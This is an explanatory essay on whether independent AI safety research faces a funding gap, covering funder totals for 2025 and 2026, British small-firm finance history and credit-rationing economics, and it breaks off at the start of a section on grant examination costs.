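# Funding gaps for independent AI safety research

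## What is independent AI safety research, and who pays for it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test how AI models behave under conditions their makers did not plan for, examine the inside of neural networks to learn how models reach their answers (interpretability), and look for training methods that keep a system's aims in line with human intentions. Others work on laws, audits and international agreements. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish the field from AI ethics, a neighbouring movement focused on bias, transparency and inequality. The two share many concerns, but people in AI safety focus mostly on severe and catastrophic outcomes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Critics consider some of these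 dangers speculative.

Independent AI safety research is done by individuals, nonprofits and academics who are not employed by the companies that build the most capable AI systems, where much other safety research takes place. "Independent" describes who employs the researchers, regardless of who funds the work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, counts as independent even though one of the funders it thanks in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) is the AI Safety Fund, which an association of AI companies supports.

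Private donors have paid for the field since it began, starting with a small circle who supported it years before governments or large companies took an interest. Campos and Schiff trace the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started in 2000 under another name and turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

### Who does the work, and what it costs

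Roughly 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. That figure includes safety teams at AI companies and staff at government institutes, but omits many academics who work on relevant problems without calling it AI safety. The number of independent researchers could therefore be much higher or lower.

The smallest unit of independent research is one person, often someone who has just left a job or finished a degree and wants six months to try an idea. Such a person has no payroll, no office and no institution to receive a grant. The next smallest is a new group of a few people, and there are many of these. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a forum post with a hand-built dataset of 323 events in the field's history, lists 24 organisations that started in 2024, the most of any year, and many of them had between one and five staff.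 Its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones, which may partly explain the 2024 peak.

The research group Timaeus began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four individual grantmakers, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. It later merged into Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, which has since received a $160 million grant. Manifund, a platform for small public grants, uses this example to raise money for the programme behind the first grant, and one success is little evidence of how the average small grant turns out.

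Established nonprofits look more like ordinary research institutes. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. It plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a policy research team, train at least 20 fellows a year and run workshops. It also keeps a shared office in Berkeley. University labs have an employer that already handles contracts, buildings and payroll, but grant money usually takes several months to pass through the university's administration. One such lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, started in 2016 with $5.6 million over two years from a single foundation.

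Salaries are the largest expense for most of these people, and computing often comes next. Training a large model or studying its internals requires expensive chips, which researchers usually rent by the hour. Those who study a company's closed model must pay for each use or ask the company for access. Other expenses include offices, accountants, insurance and lawyers to set up a charity. In tax returns from the early 2020s, total spending was about 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly mathematical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical lab that experiments on AI models. Some funders limit what they will pay towards general running costs. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that typically gives AI projects $30,000 to $100,000, allows 10 per cent.

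### How a grant differs from a loan or an investment

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose and does not get back. A lender expects repayment with interest, so it needs to know whether the borrower can repay. An investor buys a share of a company in the hope that the share will rise in value, and needs to know whether the company could become very profitable. A grantmaker, the person who finds and examines possible grants and then decides on them or recommends them to a funder, needs to know whether the work will matter and whether it would happen without the money.

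That last judgement is harder to check afterwards. A bank learns within a few years which loans were mistakes, because borrowers stop paying, but a grantmaker who funds a study of deceptive behaviour in AI models may never learn whether it made anyone safer. A grantmaker also can't charge more for a riskier project, as a bank can by raising its interest rate.

Some safety work suits investors. A company can sell security tools or testing services to firms that use AI, and *A genealogy of AI safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups. Halcyon Futures, which helps new organisations get started, offers grants of up to $3 million to nonprofits and investments of up to $5 million or more to companies. But a study that anyone can read and use for free has no revenue to share with investors, however valuable it is. The realistic options for most independent research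 are a grant, a university salary or no funding.

### What counts as a funding gap

Economists apply the term "funding gap" mainly to businesses. *The Financing of Research and Development* (Hall, 2002) surveys the evidence that companies invest too little in research. One well-known reason is that other people share the benefits of a discovery, so the firm that paid for it captures only part of the gain. Hall focuses instead on failures of finance, which can hold back research even when the firm's own gain would be large enough to justify it. Hall concludes that small and new innovative firms do face a high cost of capital, which venture capital relieves only partly. *Introduction* (Cressy, 2002), which opens an *Economic Journal* symposium on funding gaps, calls the case for government schemes to close alleged gaps in business funding highly controversial.

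Hall's separation of the two problems applies well to AI safety. Nearly all the benefit of safety research goes to people who did not pay for it, so the field depends on donors. Whether there is a funding gap is a separate question, about whether the money donors have already set aside for safety research reaches the work that deserves it.

A funding gap here means a lasting failure to fund projects that are worth their full cost, caused by how funding works rather than by the quality of the projects. Full cost includes the time spent assessing the proposal. Suppose a researcher wants $40,000 for a six-month study and a grantmaker would need $3,000 worth of working time to assess it. (The figures are invented.) If the study would do more good than the best other use of $43,000, and studies like it go unfunded year after year because nobody has time to read the proposals, there is a gap. If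 the $43,000 would do more good elsewhere, the funder is right to refuse, even though the study is good.

A field has a funding gap when worthwhile projects go unfunded, however large or small its total budget. AI safety as a whole spent under $2 million in 2014, but that may have covered most of the worthwhile projects on offer, since so few people were proposing any. A field with a thousand times as much money can still leave some unfunded. A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of a gap, because a funder that turns down nine in ten applicants may be rejecting good work or screening out bad work.

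Almost every organisation wants more money, and an exchange in May 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell that wish from a funding gap. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was short of people to examine grants. A reader objected that five well-regarded organisations could put an extra $10 million to good use right away, and asked why it was so hard to spend. Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, gave several reasons without discussing particular groups. He replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other sources is scarcer. Some could do good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar. Others found room to grow soon after their last grant, and Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months. Some are also waiting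 for a member of staff to be free.

If the funder's bar is in the right place, an organisation that falls below it is not evidence of a gap. The queue and the postponed re-examination are closer to a gap, because the obstacle is the funder's staffing. Whether they amount to a lasting failure depends on how long the wait is and whether those waiting can survive it. A large nonprofit with a year's reserves probably can, but a lone researcher with rent to pay may take another job.

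### The money, from 2014 to 2026

Early figures are rough, but they clearly show that the field was small. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Later summaries often give about $9 million for 2017, but the original article gives only a forecast of $10.5 million for that year, and its author called the 2017 data a very loose guess.

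The usual figure for AI safety funding in 2019 is $40 million, from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It covers only donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, and is based mostly on an average of one foundation's grants from 2017 to 2019. In March 2017, that foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab and now one of the largest AI companies. If the average includes that grant, the grant accounts for $10 million of the $40 million a year, and funding for independent research was smaller than the total.

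The best current picture comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which gathers what each main funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The version of 1 November 2026 has these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Forecast by a senior member of staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; the foundation has no public list of these grants |
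| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations so far, for all its causes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round; overlaps with other rows |
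| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Private communication; the 2025 figure is an estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projection from grants up to November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 | Estimate from a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projection from donations up to November |
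| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly money left by its predecessor; overlaps with Lightcone Commons |
| Sum of the rows | about 566 | about 1,850 | |

By these figures, funding more than tripled in a year. The 2025 column is the more reliable of the two, but it also has flaws. It includes about $5 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to other causes, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that about 86 per cent of the fund's 2025 giving went to AI. It also has no entry for Astralis, which was already making grants before 2026.

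The 2026 column mixes grants already made with targets and guesses. The biggest uncertainty is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and Manifund based the $250 million estimate on that statement. The programme also covers biological threats, cyber-attacks and the effects of AI on young people, so the share that will go to safety research, as defined here, is unknown.

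Some money is counted twice. Lightcone Commons, a joint funding round that started in 2026, draws on people and funds that also give in other ways, including about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund. BlueDot, which trains newcomers to the field and gives them small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. Manifund considers the overlaps too small to change the overall picture. That seems right, since removing Lightcone Commons would lower the 2026 total by less than 3 per cent.

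The sum's scope and timing are a bigger problem than its double-counting. It includes policy campaigns, training courses, conferences and media as well as research. It also counts money in the year a funder promises it, although the grantee may spend it much later. Coefficient, for example, recently granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. The 2014 to 2016 figures were meant to count money when researchers spent it, so the jump from $6.6 million to $1,850 million overstates the growth in actual work. The true increase is still enormous, since Coefficient's forecast for 2026 is 25 times the 2019 estimate for the field.

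Manifund's grant database, Trace, comes closest to a complete record of AI safety funding. It listed $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* (2026) appeared in August, and $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders by November. Both totals include rough guesses for grants whose size is not public. The table's two columns add up to $2.4 billion, which suggests that the field received most of its funding to date in 2025 and 2026. Headcount has grown far more slowly, by roughly a fifth a year in technical research up to 2025.

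### One dominant funder

Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025. Formerly called Open Philanthropy, it was the field's first large donor, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $168 million for technical safety, security and training in the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on the way for 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. Using $351 million instead of the table's $409 million would lower Coefficient's 2025 share to 69 per cent.

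For 2026 the share falls to 54 per cent, because other funders are growing even faster. Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, the least certain row in the table. Without it, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent. Outside Coefficient, Moskovitz also gives about $5 million of the first Lightcone Commons round and $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from that fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. If none of Moskovitz's other giving is already counted in Coefficient's billion, the two together make up about 56 per cent of the total.

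Coefficient is trying to widen its donor base. Across all its causes, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The same staff advise the new donors, so the source of the money has changed more than who chooses the grants. A researcher whose subject does not interest those staff therefore has fewer potential funders than the number of rows in the table implies. Governments also fund some work, but the sums that *A genealogy of AI safety* itemises for the main public programmes total roughly $310 million over several years, less than Coefficient gave in 2025.

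Dependence on one donor has hurt the field before. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to give money back. Nothing suggests that Good Ventures is in similar danger, but the episode helps explain why grantees want several funders and why FAR.AI made a point of naming five.

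### Where small projects fit in

Four funders in the table aim mainly at individuals and young projects: BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $33 million in 2026, or under 2 per cent of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the best-known source of small grants, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026. BlueDot's grantmaking, by contrast, grew from almost nothing to about $9 million in under a year.

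A low share does not prove neglect, because a few million dollars can pay for many small projects. Larger funders also make small grants; the smallest on Coefficient's recent list is $12,000. Limited access to funders is a better reason for concern. Manifund marks only six of the thirteen funders as open to general applications, and those six account for about $142 million of the expected 2026 money, or 8 per cent. The rest mostly find grantees through their own research and contacts, though Coefficient takes applications in certain areas. In September 2026 it also invited founders to propose new organisations, with funding starting at $200,000. Someone who needs $30,000 and knows nobody at a foundation has far fewer funders to approach.

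Several people who work on the problem believe the main shortage is now of grantmakers' time rather than money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), which announces a public database of projects that need funding, predicts billions in new donations, partly from employees of AI companies, but too few people to allocate them well, especially to smaller projects. Muehlhauser also attributes unspent money to a lack of grantmakers. The announcement was meant to attract funders, and Muehlhauser was recruiting job applicants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between outsiders would be. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as its main limit, and expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", in favour of its most important bets. Can a field with nearly two billion dollars a year still leave good small projects unfunded, and if so, would more money fix the problem?

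## Why do sound small firms fail to raise money?

British manufacturers had a similar complaint during the Depression. Smaller firms said they could not raise money in London, one of the world's great financial centres, for new machinery or a bigger factory. In 1929 the government appointed a committee under Hugh Macmillan to examine how well the financial system served industry. Its 1931 report briefly described the shortage of funding for smaller firms, which economists still call the Macmillan gap.

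### The Macmillan gap

The passage concerned long-term capital in sums up to about £200,000, or more than £10 million in today's money, so many of the firms were substantial businesses. According to the extract in The Spectator's *Help for the Small Industrialist* (1934), witnesses had told the committee that these firms struggled to raise capital "even when the security offered is perfectly sound". The committee accepted the complaint and attributed the difficulty to how each source of capital worked.

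A public share issue cost too much relative to the small sum being raised. Investment trusts, which hold shares for their investors, disliked small issues because the shares would be hard to sell and the companies would need close watching. Issuing houses, which bring new shares to market, could not leave their money tied up in shares that nobody else wanted.

Bank loans were inadequate for a different reason. Depositors could ask for their money back at any moment, so a bank needed assets it could quickly turn into cash. A ten-year loan was hard to turn into cash, even if it was secured on a good factory. Banks therefore lent to small firms for short periods, which helped with wages and stock but not with a new building.

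Brokers and private investors in a small firm's own district handled many small issues of securities, and the committee thought this might often be the best method. For the rest, it suggested a specialist company that would sell its own shares and bonds to the public and spread the money over many small businesses.

One finance house tried the idea in 1934 through a new subsidiary, Credit for Industry, which had capital of £250,000 and lent £77,000 within weeks of opening. The Spectator also reported a large number of applications, which is evidence that many firms wanted money but not that they deserved it.

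### A company built to fill the gap

A much larger attempt followed the Second World War. In January 1945 the Chancellor, Sir John Anderson, told Parliament that the banks would set up the Industrial and Commercial Finance Corporation (ICFC). It was to have £15 million of capital and could borrow another £30 million (Hansard, 1945). It would make medium- and long-term loans of about £5,000 to £200,000.

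The high-street banks owned almost all of the company. Barclays took £2.6 million of the shares and Lloyds £2.3 million, according to *Britain's Huge Concerns*, a newspaper report from July 1945. The Bank of England had helped to plan the company but put in only £500,000, according to *Committee on Post-War Domestic Finance*, a chapter of the Bank's wartime history. The commercial banks were reluctant to take part. Some doubted that the gap existed, and the banks agreed partly to keep the government from interfering further in their business, according to Redburn Review's *How 3i Reinvented itself* (2025). Coopey and Clarke's *3i*, a history of the company, also traces its founding to pressure and counter-pressure among politicians, civil servants and bankers.

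Two objections from that day's debate are still relevant. Sir William Beveridge, the architect of Britain's welfare state, complained that the company would do nothing for anyone who needed less than £5,000. Anderson, who had already said that ordinary banks could usually supply such sums, replied that existing controls did not stop people from setting up small companies, which could generally issue up to £10,000 of securities a year without official approval. Sir Herbert Williams pointed out that the company would create no new savings and would divert money from other borrowers. Anderson conceded that capital was limited. A new lender of this kind is therefore worth having only if the firms it finds are better than those that lose funding as a result.

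Finding sound small firms took a great deal of work. ICFC hired engineers, property valuers and management experts to examine applicants. Its staff visited factories as well as reading accounts, and they assessed the people in charge. Its chairman, Lord Piercy (1963), reported in *ICFC Today* that by 1963 it had put £94 million into more than 1,200 businesses, which comes to less than £80,000 each. Piercy had found it hard to win the confidence of businessmen from an office in the City of London, so ICFC opened a branch in Birmingham around 1951 and had nine by 1963. Local staff could pick up what economists call soft information, which is knowledge about an applicant that is hard to write down or pass on.

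ICFC gave borrowers ten to twenty years to repay and mostly left the owners alone. According to *The Evolution of Private Equity* (Toms, Wilson and Wright, 2015), ICFC's staff compared each firm's monthly accounts with its budget but spent only about 11 hours a year in informal contact with the firm, roughly a tenth of what more active investors spend.

The business historians Toms and colleagues judge ICFC's results up to 1973 to be limited. But it was profitable, and in the three years to 1968 the firms it backed earned 13.5 per cent before interest, against 12.3 per cent for companies on the stock exchange. These figures suggest there were sound businesses in the range that other investors neglected, although they provide little evidence about the firms ICFC turned down.

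ICFC was also cautious. In 1952 only 8 per cent of its money was in shares, and in the mid-1950s only 15 per cent of the cases it supported were entirely new ventures. Critics accused it of preferring larger firms when times were bad. Its record is better evidence of a gap for established companies that wanted to grow than for people starting from nothing.

The banks that owned ICFC treated it as a competitor, sent it cases they considered hopeless, and until the late 1950s often limited how much capital it got or charged it more for the money. In 1959 ICFC raised £10 million by selling bonds to outside investors, which reduced the banks' control over it.

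### Why it moved to larger deals

ICFC merged in 1973 with a sister company that served large firms, and later took the name 3i. With more money available, it moved into buyouts, in which managers or outside investors buy an established company, usually with heavy borrowing. Competitors had also appeared, because ICFC had shown that professional investors could profit from unlisted companies. 3i itself listed on the stock exchange in 1994 and gradually concentrated on fewer, larger deals. After heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis, a new chief executive cut staff and the number of investments further. By 2025 one Dutch discount chain made up 71 per cent of 3i's portfolio, Redburn Review reports.

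An investor who can handle only so many companies, and must study each of them whatever its size, will usually earn more from large ones. Neither Redburn Review nor Toms and colleagues, however, attribute the change to the cost of examining small firms. Other British investors made the same change. Sir David Cooksey, who founded one of the country's first venture capital firms, recalled that the industry had invested about £250 million in the 1980s when its trade association was new, and that it regularly invested more than £1 billion a year in the following decade. Yet he wrote in his foreword to *Funding Technology* (2006) that there still appeared to be a gap between £500,000 and £3 million, because so many investors had moved on to larger deals.

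In 2011 five British banks set up another company to finance smaller firms, the Business Growth Fund, with £2.5 billion. Its chief executive told Parliament that it financed growth rather than start-ups.

### Why lenders do not simply charge more

In the 1930s, some of the banks' critics complained that loans were too expensive, and others said they could not get one on any terms. The second complaint is harder to explain, because we might expect a bank with more applicants than money to raise its interest rate until some withdraw, just as a shop with more customers than goods can raise its prices. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss, 1981) explains why a bank may refuse applicants instead.

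The argument assumes that borrowers know more about their projects than the bank does. Suppose every applicant needs to borrow 100 for a year. Four in five have a safe project that is certain to return 115. One in five has a risky project that returns 150 half the time and nothing otherwise. The bank knows these proportions but can't tell which applicants have the risky project, so it has to charge everyone the same rate.

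At 15 per cent interest, a safe borrower repays 115 and just breaks even. A risky borrower repays 115 half the time, so the bank gets back 57.5 on average. Across all its borrowers, the bank therefore expects 0.8 × 115 + 0.2 × 57.5 = 103.5 for each 100 it lends.

If the bank charged more than 15 per cent interest, the safe borrowers would owe more than their projects earn, so they would leave. The risky ones would stay, because they pay the higher rate only if they succeed and lose nothing if they fail. Even at 50 per cent, which would take everything a successful project earns, the bank would get back only 75 on average.

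| Terms of the loan | Safe borrower's gain | Risky borrower's average gain | Bank's average receipt per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% interest | 0 | 17.5 | 103.5 |
| 20% interest | Does not borrow | 15 | 60 |
| 50% interest | Does not borrow | 0 | 75 |
| 15% interest and a pledge of 40 | 0 | Does not borrow (would lose 2.5) | 115 |

The bank's best rate is therefore 15 per cent, even if it has more applicants than money. Suppose that savers will put up enough money at 3 per cent to fund only 70 of every 100 applicants, and would want 5 per cent to fund the rest. The bank can't afford to pay 5 per cent when its loans bring in 3.5 per cent, so it turns away 30 applicants, some with projects as good as those it funds. Offering to pay a higher rate doesn't help them, because only a risky borrower would gladly make that offer.

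Economists call this credit rationing. In this example it wastes good opportunities, since the average project returns 107 and would be worth funding even at 5 per cent. The bank collects only 103.5, and the other 3.5 goes to risky borrowers, who keep the gains when their projects succeed but leave the bank with the loss when they fail.

Stiglitz and Weiss assumed that every project had the same average return and differed only in how widely its results could vary. In this example, the risky projects also have lower average returns, but a higher interest rate still drives out the safest borrowers first, as in their model.

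They also described a danger that arises after the loan is made. A borrower who can choose between projects may take more risk than the lender would like. At 15 per cent, the safe project in the example pays the borrower nothing after interest and the gamble pays 17.5 on average, so anyone free to pick either would choose the gamble. A higher rate can make the gamble more tempting. This is one reason lenders read monthly accounts and restrict what a borrower may do with the money.

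### What a pledge of property can do

A bank can also ask for collateral, property that it may take if the borrower does not repay. Helmut Bester showed in *Screening vs. Rationing in Credit Markets with Imperfect Information* (1985) that collateral can end the rationing, because borrowers reveal what they know about their projects by accepting or refusing the terms.

Suppose the bank charges 15 per cent interest and also requires collateral worth 40. The collateral costs a safe borrower nothing, because a safe borrower always repays. A risky borrower would gain 35 half the time and lose 40 the other half, an average loss of 2.5. Only safe borrowers therefore apply, and the bank does not have to examine anyone.

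Competition between banks would then lower the interest rate, and banks would have to require a larger pledge. At 4 per cent interest a successful gambler keeps 46, so a pledge of 40 no longer deters gamblers and the bank must ask for more than 46. In Bester's model, banks offer a choice between a low rate with a large pledge and a high rate with a small one. The safest borrowers choose the large pledge because they expect to keep it.

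Offering collateral works only for people with something to pledge. Suppose that only half of the safe borrowers own property, and that they take the secured loans. Of every 100 original applicants, 40 safe and 20 risky ones still want unsecured loans. At 15 per cent interest, the bank can expect to get back only about 96 for every 100 it lends them, so it stops making unsecured loans. The 40 safe borrowers without property were worth lending to as part of the larger group, and their projects are no worse than before, but now none of them can borrow.

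Collateral can improve the market as a whole while making it harder for people without property to get a loan. Their projects don't explain why banks refuse them, and a bank that could identify them as sound borrowers would lend to them. If identifying them costs little enough, this is a funding gap in the full sense.

Pledging a house is also riskier in practice than in the example, because no business is certain to succeed and the owner could lose the house. Some people with sound plans will prefer not to borrow. Because they never apply, someone looking at a bank's records could easily mistake them for people who did not need money.

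### The cost of finding out

Instead of requiring a pledge, the bank could investigate the firm, but most of the cost of doing so is fixed. Someone has to read the accounts, visit the premises and check the owner's claims, whether the firm wants £20,000 or £2 million.

In the example, the bank collects 103.5 on each 100 it lends and pays savers 103, which leaves 0.5 for its own expenses. If examining each loan costs £2,000, a loan must be at least £400,000 to cover that. A £40,000 loan would leave the bank only £200 towards the £2,000, so it would lose £1,800. It can't make up the difference by charging small firms more, because the safe ones would leave.

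That calculation is harsh because it assumes that the examination has no effect on which applicants get the money. Suppose a £2,000 examination always shows whether an applicant is safe. The bank examines five people, finds the four safe ones and spends £2,500 for every loan it makes. It can now earn up to £12 on every £100 it lends, the difference between the £115 it receives and the £103 it pays savers, so the smallest worthwhile loan falls to about £21,000. Real examinations fall somewhere between useless and perfect. The bank can also spread the cost over a long loan or several loans to the same customer, as long as it does not need to repeat the whole examination each time.

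Lenders are sometimes right to refuse a safe project because examining it would cost too much. If a safe project needs £10,000 and would earn £1,200 more than the cost of the funds, spending £2,000 to find out that it is safe would be a waste. The examination is part of the project's full cost, so there is no funding gap in that case. A safe project that needs £100,000 would earn £12,000 more than its funds cost, which would easily cover a good examination. If nobody carries one out, perhaps because lenders have no staff who understand the business, sound firms that need that much can go without money for years.

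Barclays seems to have found a profitable niche in lending to technology companies. Its specialist team for these companies lost only a sixth as much as the bank's average over ten years, as the team's former head, Matthew Bullock, told Parliament in the Science and Technology Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2012). The team monitored its borrowers very closely, but the low losses were also partly due to good security, because it lent mainly against money that large, reliable customers had agreed to pay those companies. A company with no customers yet could not have borrowed on the same terms. Bullock was also describing his own record.

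Of the obstacles described so far, the fixed cost of examining applicants is the most likely to affect grants too, because grantmakers have to examine them even though there is no loan to repay.

### When ignorance leads to too much lending

The case for a gap rests on an assumption about which borrowers leave when loans become expensive. In *Too Much Investment* (1987), David de Meza and David Webb changed that assumption and reached the opposite conclusion, that there is too much lending. In their model, the lender again knows less than the borrower, but projects earn the same amount if they succeed and differ in their chances of success.

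In another invented example, every project costs 100 and returns 150 if it succeeds. Four in five applicants have an 80 per cent chance of success, so their projects return 120 on average. The rest have a 60 per cent chance, so theirs return 90 on average. Each owner also gives up 5 in wages to run a project, and the bank pays 3 per cent for its funds.

If the bank can't tell the applicants apart, it must charge about 36 per cent to cover the failures. At that rate a weak applicant gains 8.4 on average, more than the 5 given up in wages, and so borrows. The bank breaks even because the stronger borrowers, who repay more often, cover the losses on the weaker ones. The money lent to weaker borrowers is wasted, since it costs 103 and brings back 90.

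Raising the rate to 42 per cent would now help, because the weak applicants would gain only 4.8 and leave, while the strong ones would still gain 6.4 and stay. But no bank can hold its rate that high, because a competitor would undercut it. In this market, a tax on lending could do some good, and a subsidy for small firms would increase the waste.

Both arguments are logically sound, so the disagreement is about the facts. Stiglitz and Weiss are closer to the truth if cautious people with safe, modest plans are the first to give up when borrowing is difficult, while de Meza and Webb are closer if the first to give up are people who privately doubt that their plans will work. Who gives up first probably varies by industry. This is one reason the case for government help is as controversial as Cressy found, since a policy that corrects one of these problems makes the other worse.

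De Meza and Webb also weaken the common inference that small firms get too little money if lenders know little about them. Evidence that lenders are poorly informed therefore can't establish a funding gap without evidence about the firms that go unfunded.

### Testing for a gap

Evidence that credit helps firms grow is hard to get. Firms that borrow more tend to grow faster, but lenders also prefer firms that are already doing well. A useful test needs some firms to receive more credit for a reason unrelated to their prospects.

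The Indian government requires banks to lend a share of their money to priority borrowers, including small industrial firms. In 1998 it raised the limit on a qualifying firm's plant and machinery from 6.5 million rupees to 30 million, and in 2000 it lowered the limit to 10 million. Some medium-sized firms therefore gained easier access to credit and lost it two years later. *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (2014), by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, compares them with smaller firms that had qualified throughout, using the records of about 250 customers of one bank.

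The newly eligible firms used the extra credit to produce more, which suggests that they had been short of it. A firm that already had all the credit it wanted would also have accepted a cheap loan, but would have used it to pay off a more expensive one. The newly eligible firms' borrowing, sales and profits grew faster after 1998 and slowed after 2000, and Banerjee and Duflo found no sign that they were just replacing other loans. The implied return on the extra capital was above 70 per cent a year, several times what the bank charged.

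This is strong evidence that lenders were holding back some sound firms. It is weaker evidence about countries with more competition among lenders. The bank already knew all of these firms, so the evidence does not cover new firms with no banking history.

American evidence suggests that lack of property does not keep many capable people out of business. If it did, richer households should be noticeably more likely to start firms. *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship* (Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi, 2004) used a long-running survey of American families and found almost no relationship between a household's wealth and its chance of starting a business, except among the richest 5 per cent or so. But many small businesses need little money to start, so the finding is weaker evidence about ventures that need costly equipment or years of development.

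In Britain, interviews with investors and firms seeking money suggest that weak applications explain much of the apparent shortage of funding. Baldock and North, in *The role of UK government hybrid venture capital funds*, studied three programmes that combined public and private money to buy shares in young companies. Fund managers typically received 500 applications a year for each fund, interviewed about 10 per cent of the applicants and funded fewer than 2 per cent. They immediately rejected many applicants for failing to meet basic criteria. Others had underestimated how much money they needed or did not understand what investors wanted.

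Some of the rejected firms may have been sound businesses whose owners wrote poor applications. Baldock and North's interviews with 32 successful applicants are more telling. Of those in the two earlier programmes, 69 per cent believed they could have raised the money elsewhere, and two-thirds of those in the third said they definitely would have. Public money had mostly gone to companies that private investors also liked.

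The public money was still useful. In the earlier programmes, 38 per cent of companies said their project could not have gone ahead without it, and another 31 per cent said the project would have been slower or smaller. These answers are not entirely consistent with what the companies said about other funding. Of the 16 companies in that group, 11 (69 per cent) said other money was available and 6 (38 per cent) said the project could not have gone ahead without public money, so at least one said both. People are not very reliable judges of what would have happened otherwise.

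The study also raises a problem for anyone trying to fill a gap, because the fund managers wanted high returns for their investors and so chose the most obviously promising companies. Baldock and North argue that public funds should instead look at firms just below that level, which might succeed with help but struggle to attract private investors. If there is a gap, it is most likely among those firms, but nobody interviewed them.

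### Does Britain still have a gap?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, reviewed small firms' access to finance in 2026 because British small businesses were borrowing less than those in other countries. Its September review found no evidence that its rules were a major barrier, but it did find difficulties among both borrowers and lenders (Ingham, 2026, *FCA finds no evidence its rules block SME access to finance*). Many owners did not know what kinds of finance existed or could not compare them. The problems were worst for the smallest businesses, which make up about 95 per cent of the total.

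The regulator also found that personal guarantees, which can put an owner's home at risk if the company fails, could deter people from borrowing. This is the hidden drawback of collateral described above. It makes weak demand hard to distinguish from a failure of supply, because an owner who won't risk the house appears not to want a loan but might take one on other terms.

The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, puts more of the blame on lenders. Its interim chief executive, David Hourican, said in November 2026 that banks and other lenders were too cautious with small firms (Young, 2026, *British Business Bank aims to "reawaken" risk appetite for SME lending*). The government had given the bank another £3 billion of capacity for its guarantee scheme, which covers 70 per cent of a loan if the borrower defaults. It also plans 85,000 loans of up to £25,000 for new business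 owners over five years. In 1945 Anderson left loans of that size to the ordinary banks.

Whether the guarantees are a good idea depends on which economists are right about the borrowers. In the Stiglitz and Weiss example, a 70 per cent guarantee would raise the bank's average receipt at 15 per cent interest from 103.5 to 110.5. The bank could then pay savers 5 per cent and lend to the 30 applicants it had turned away, costing taxpayers an average of 7 per loan. In de Meza and Webb's market, the same guarantee would let the bank lower its rate, attracting even more people with poor projects.

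Hourican's bank exists to fill this gap, which gives him a reason to believe in it, and he offers an opinion rather than a measurement. Two months earlier, his predecessor, Louis Taylor, had warned that too much public money could lead private investors to leave profitable work to the state, though he did not think this had happened yet. The FCA has less at stake, but its findings mostly explain why owners do not apply or choose the wrong loan. They do not establish how many sound firms asked for money at a fair price and were refused.

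## Does the cost of examining a grant shut out small projects?

A grantmaker considering $20,000 for a stranger has to do much of the same work as one considering $2 million. Someone must read the proposal, interview the applicant, ask other people about the applicant's earlier work, check that the grant is legal, send the money and find out later what came of it. Unlike a bank, a grantmaker earns no interest to cover the cost of this work, so it has to consider what else it could do with the time.

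### What each grant costs to make

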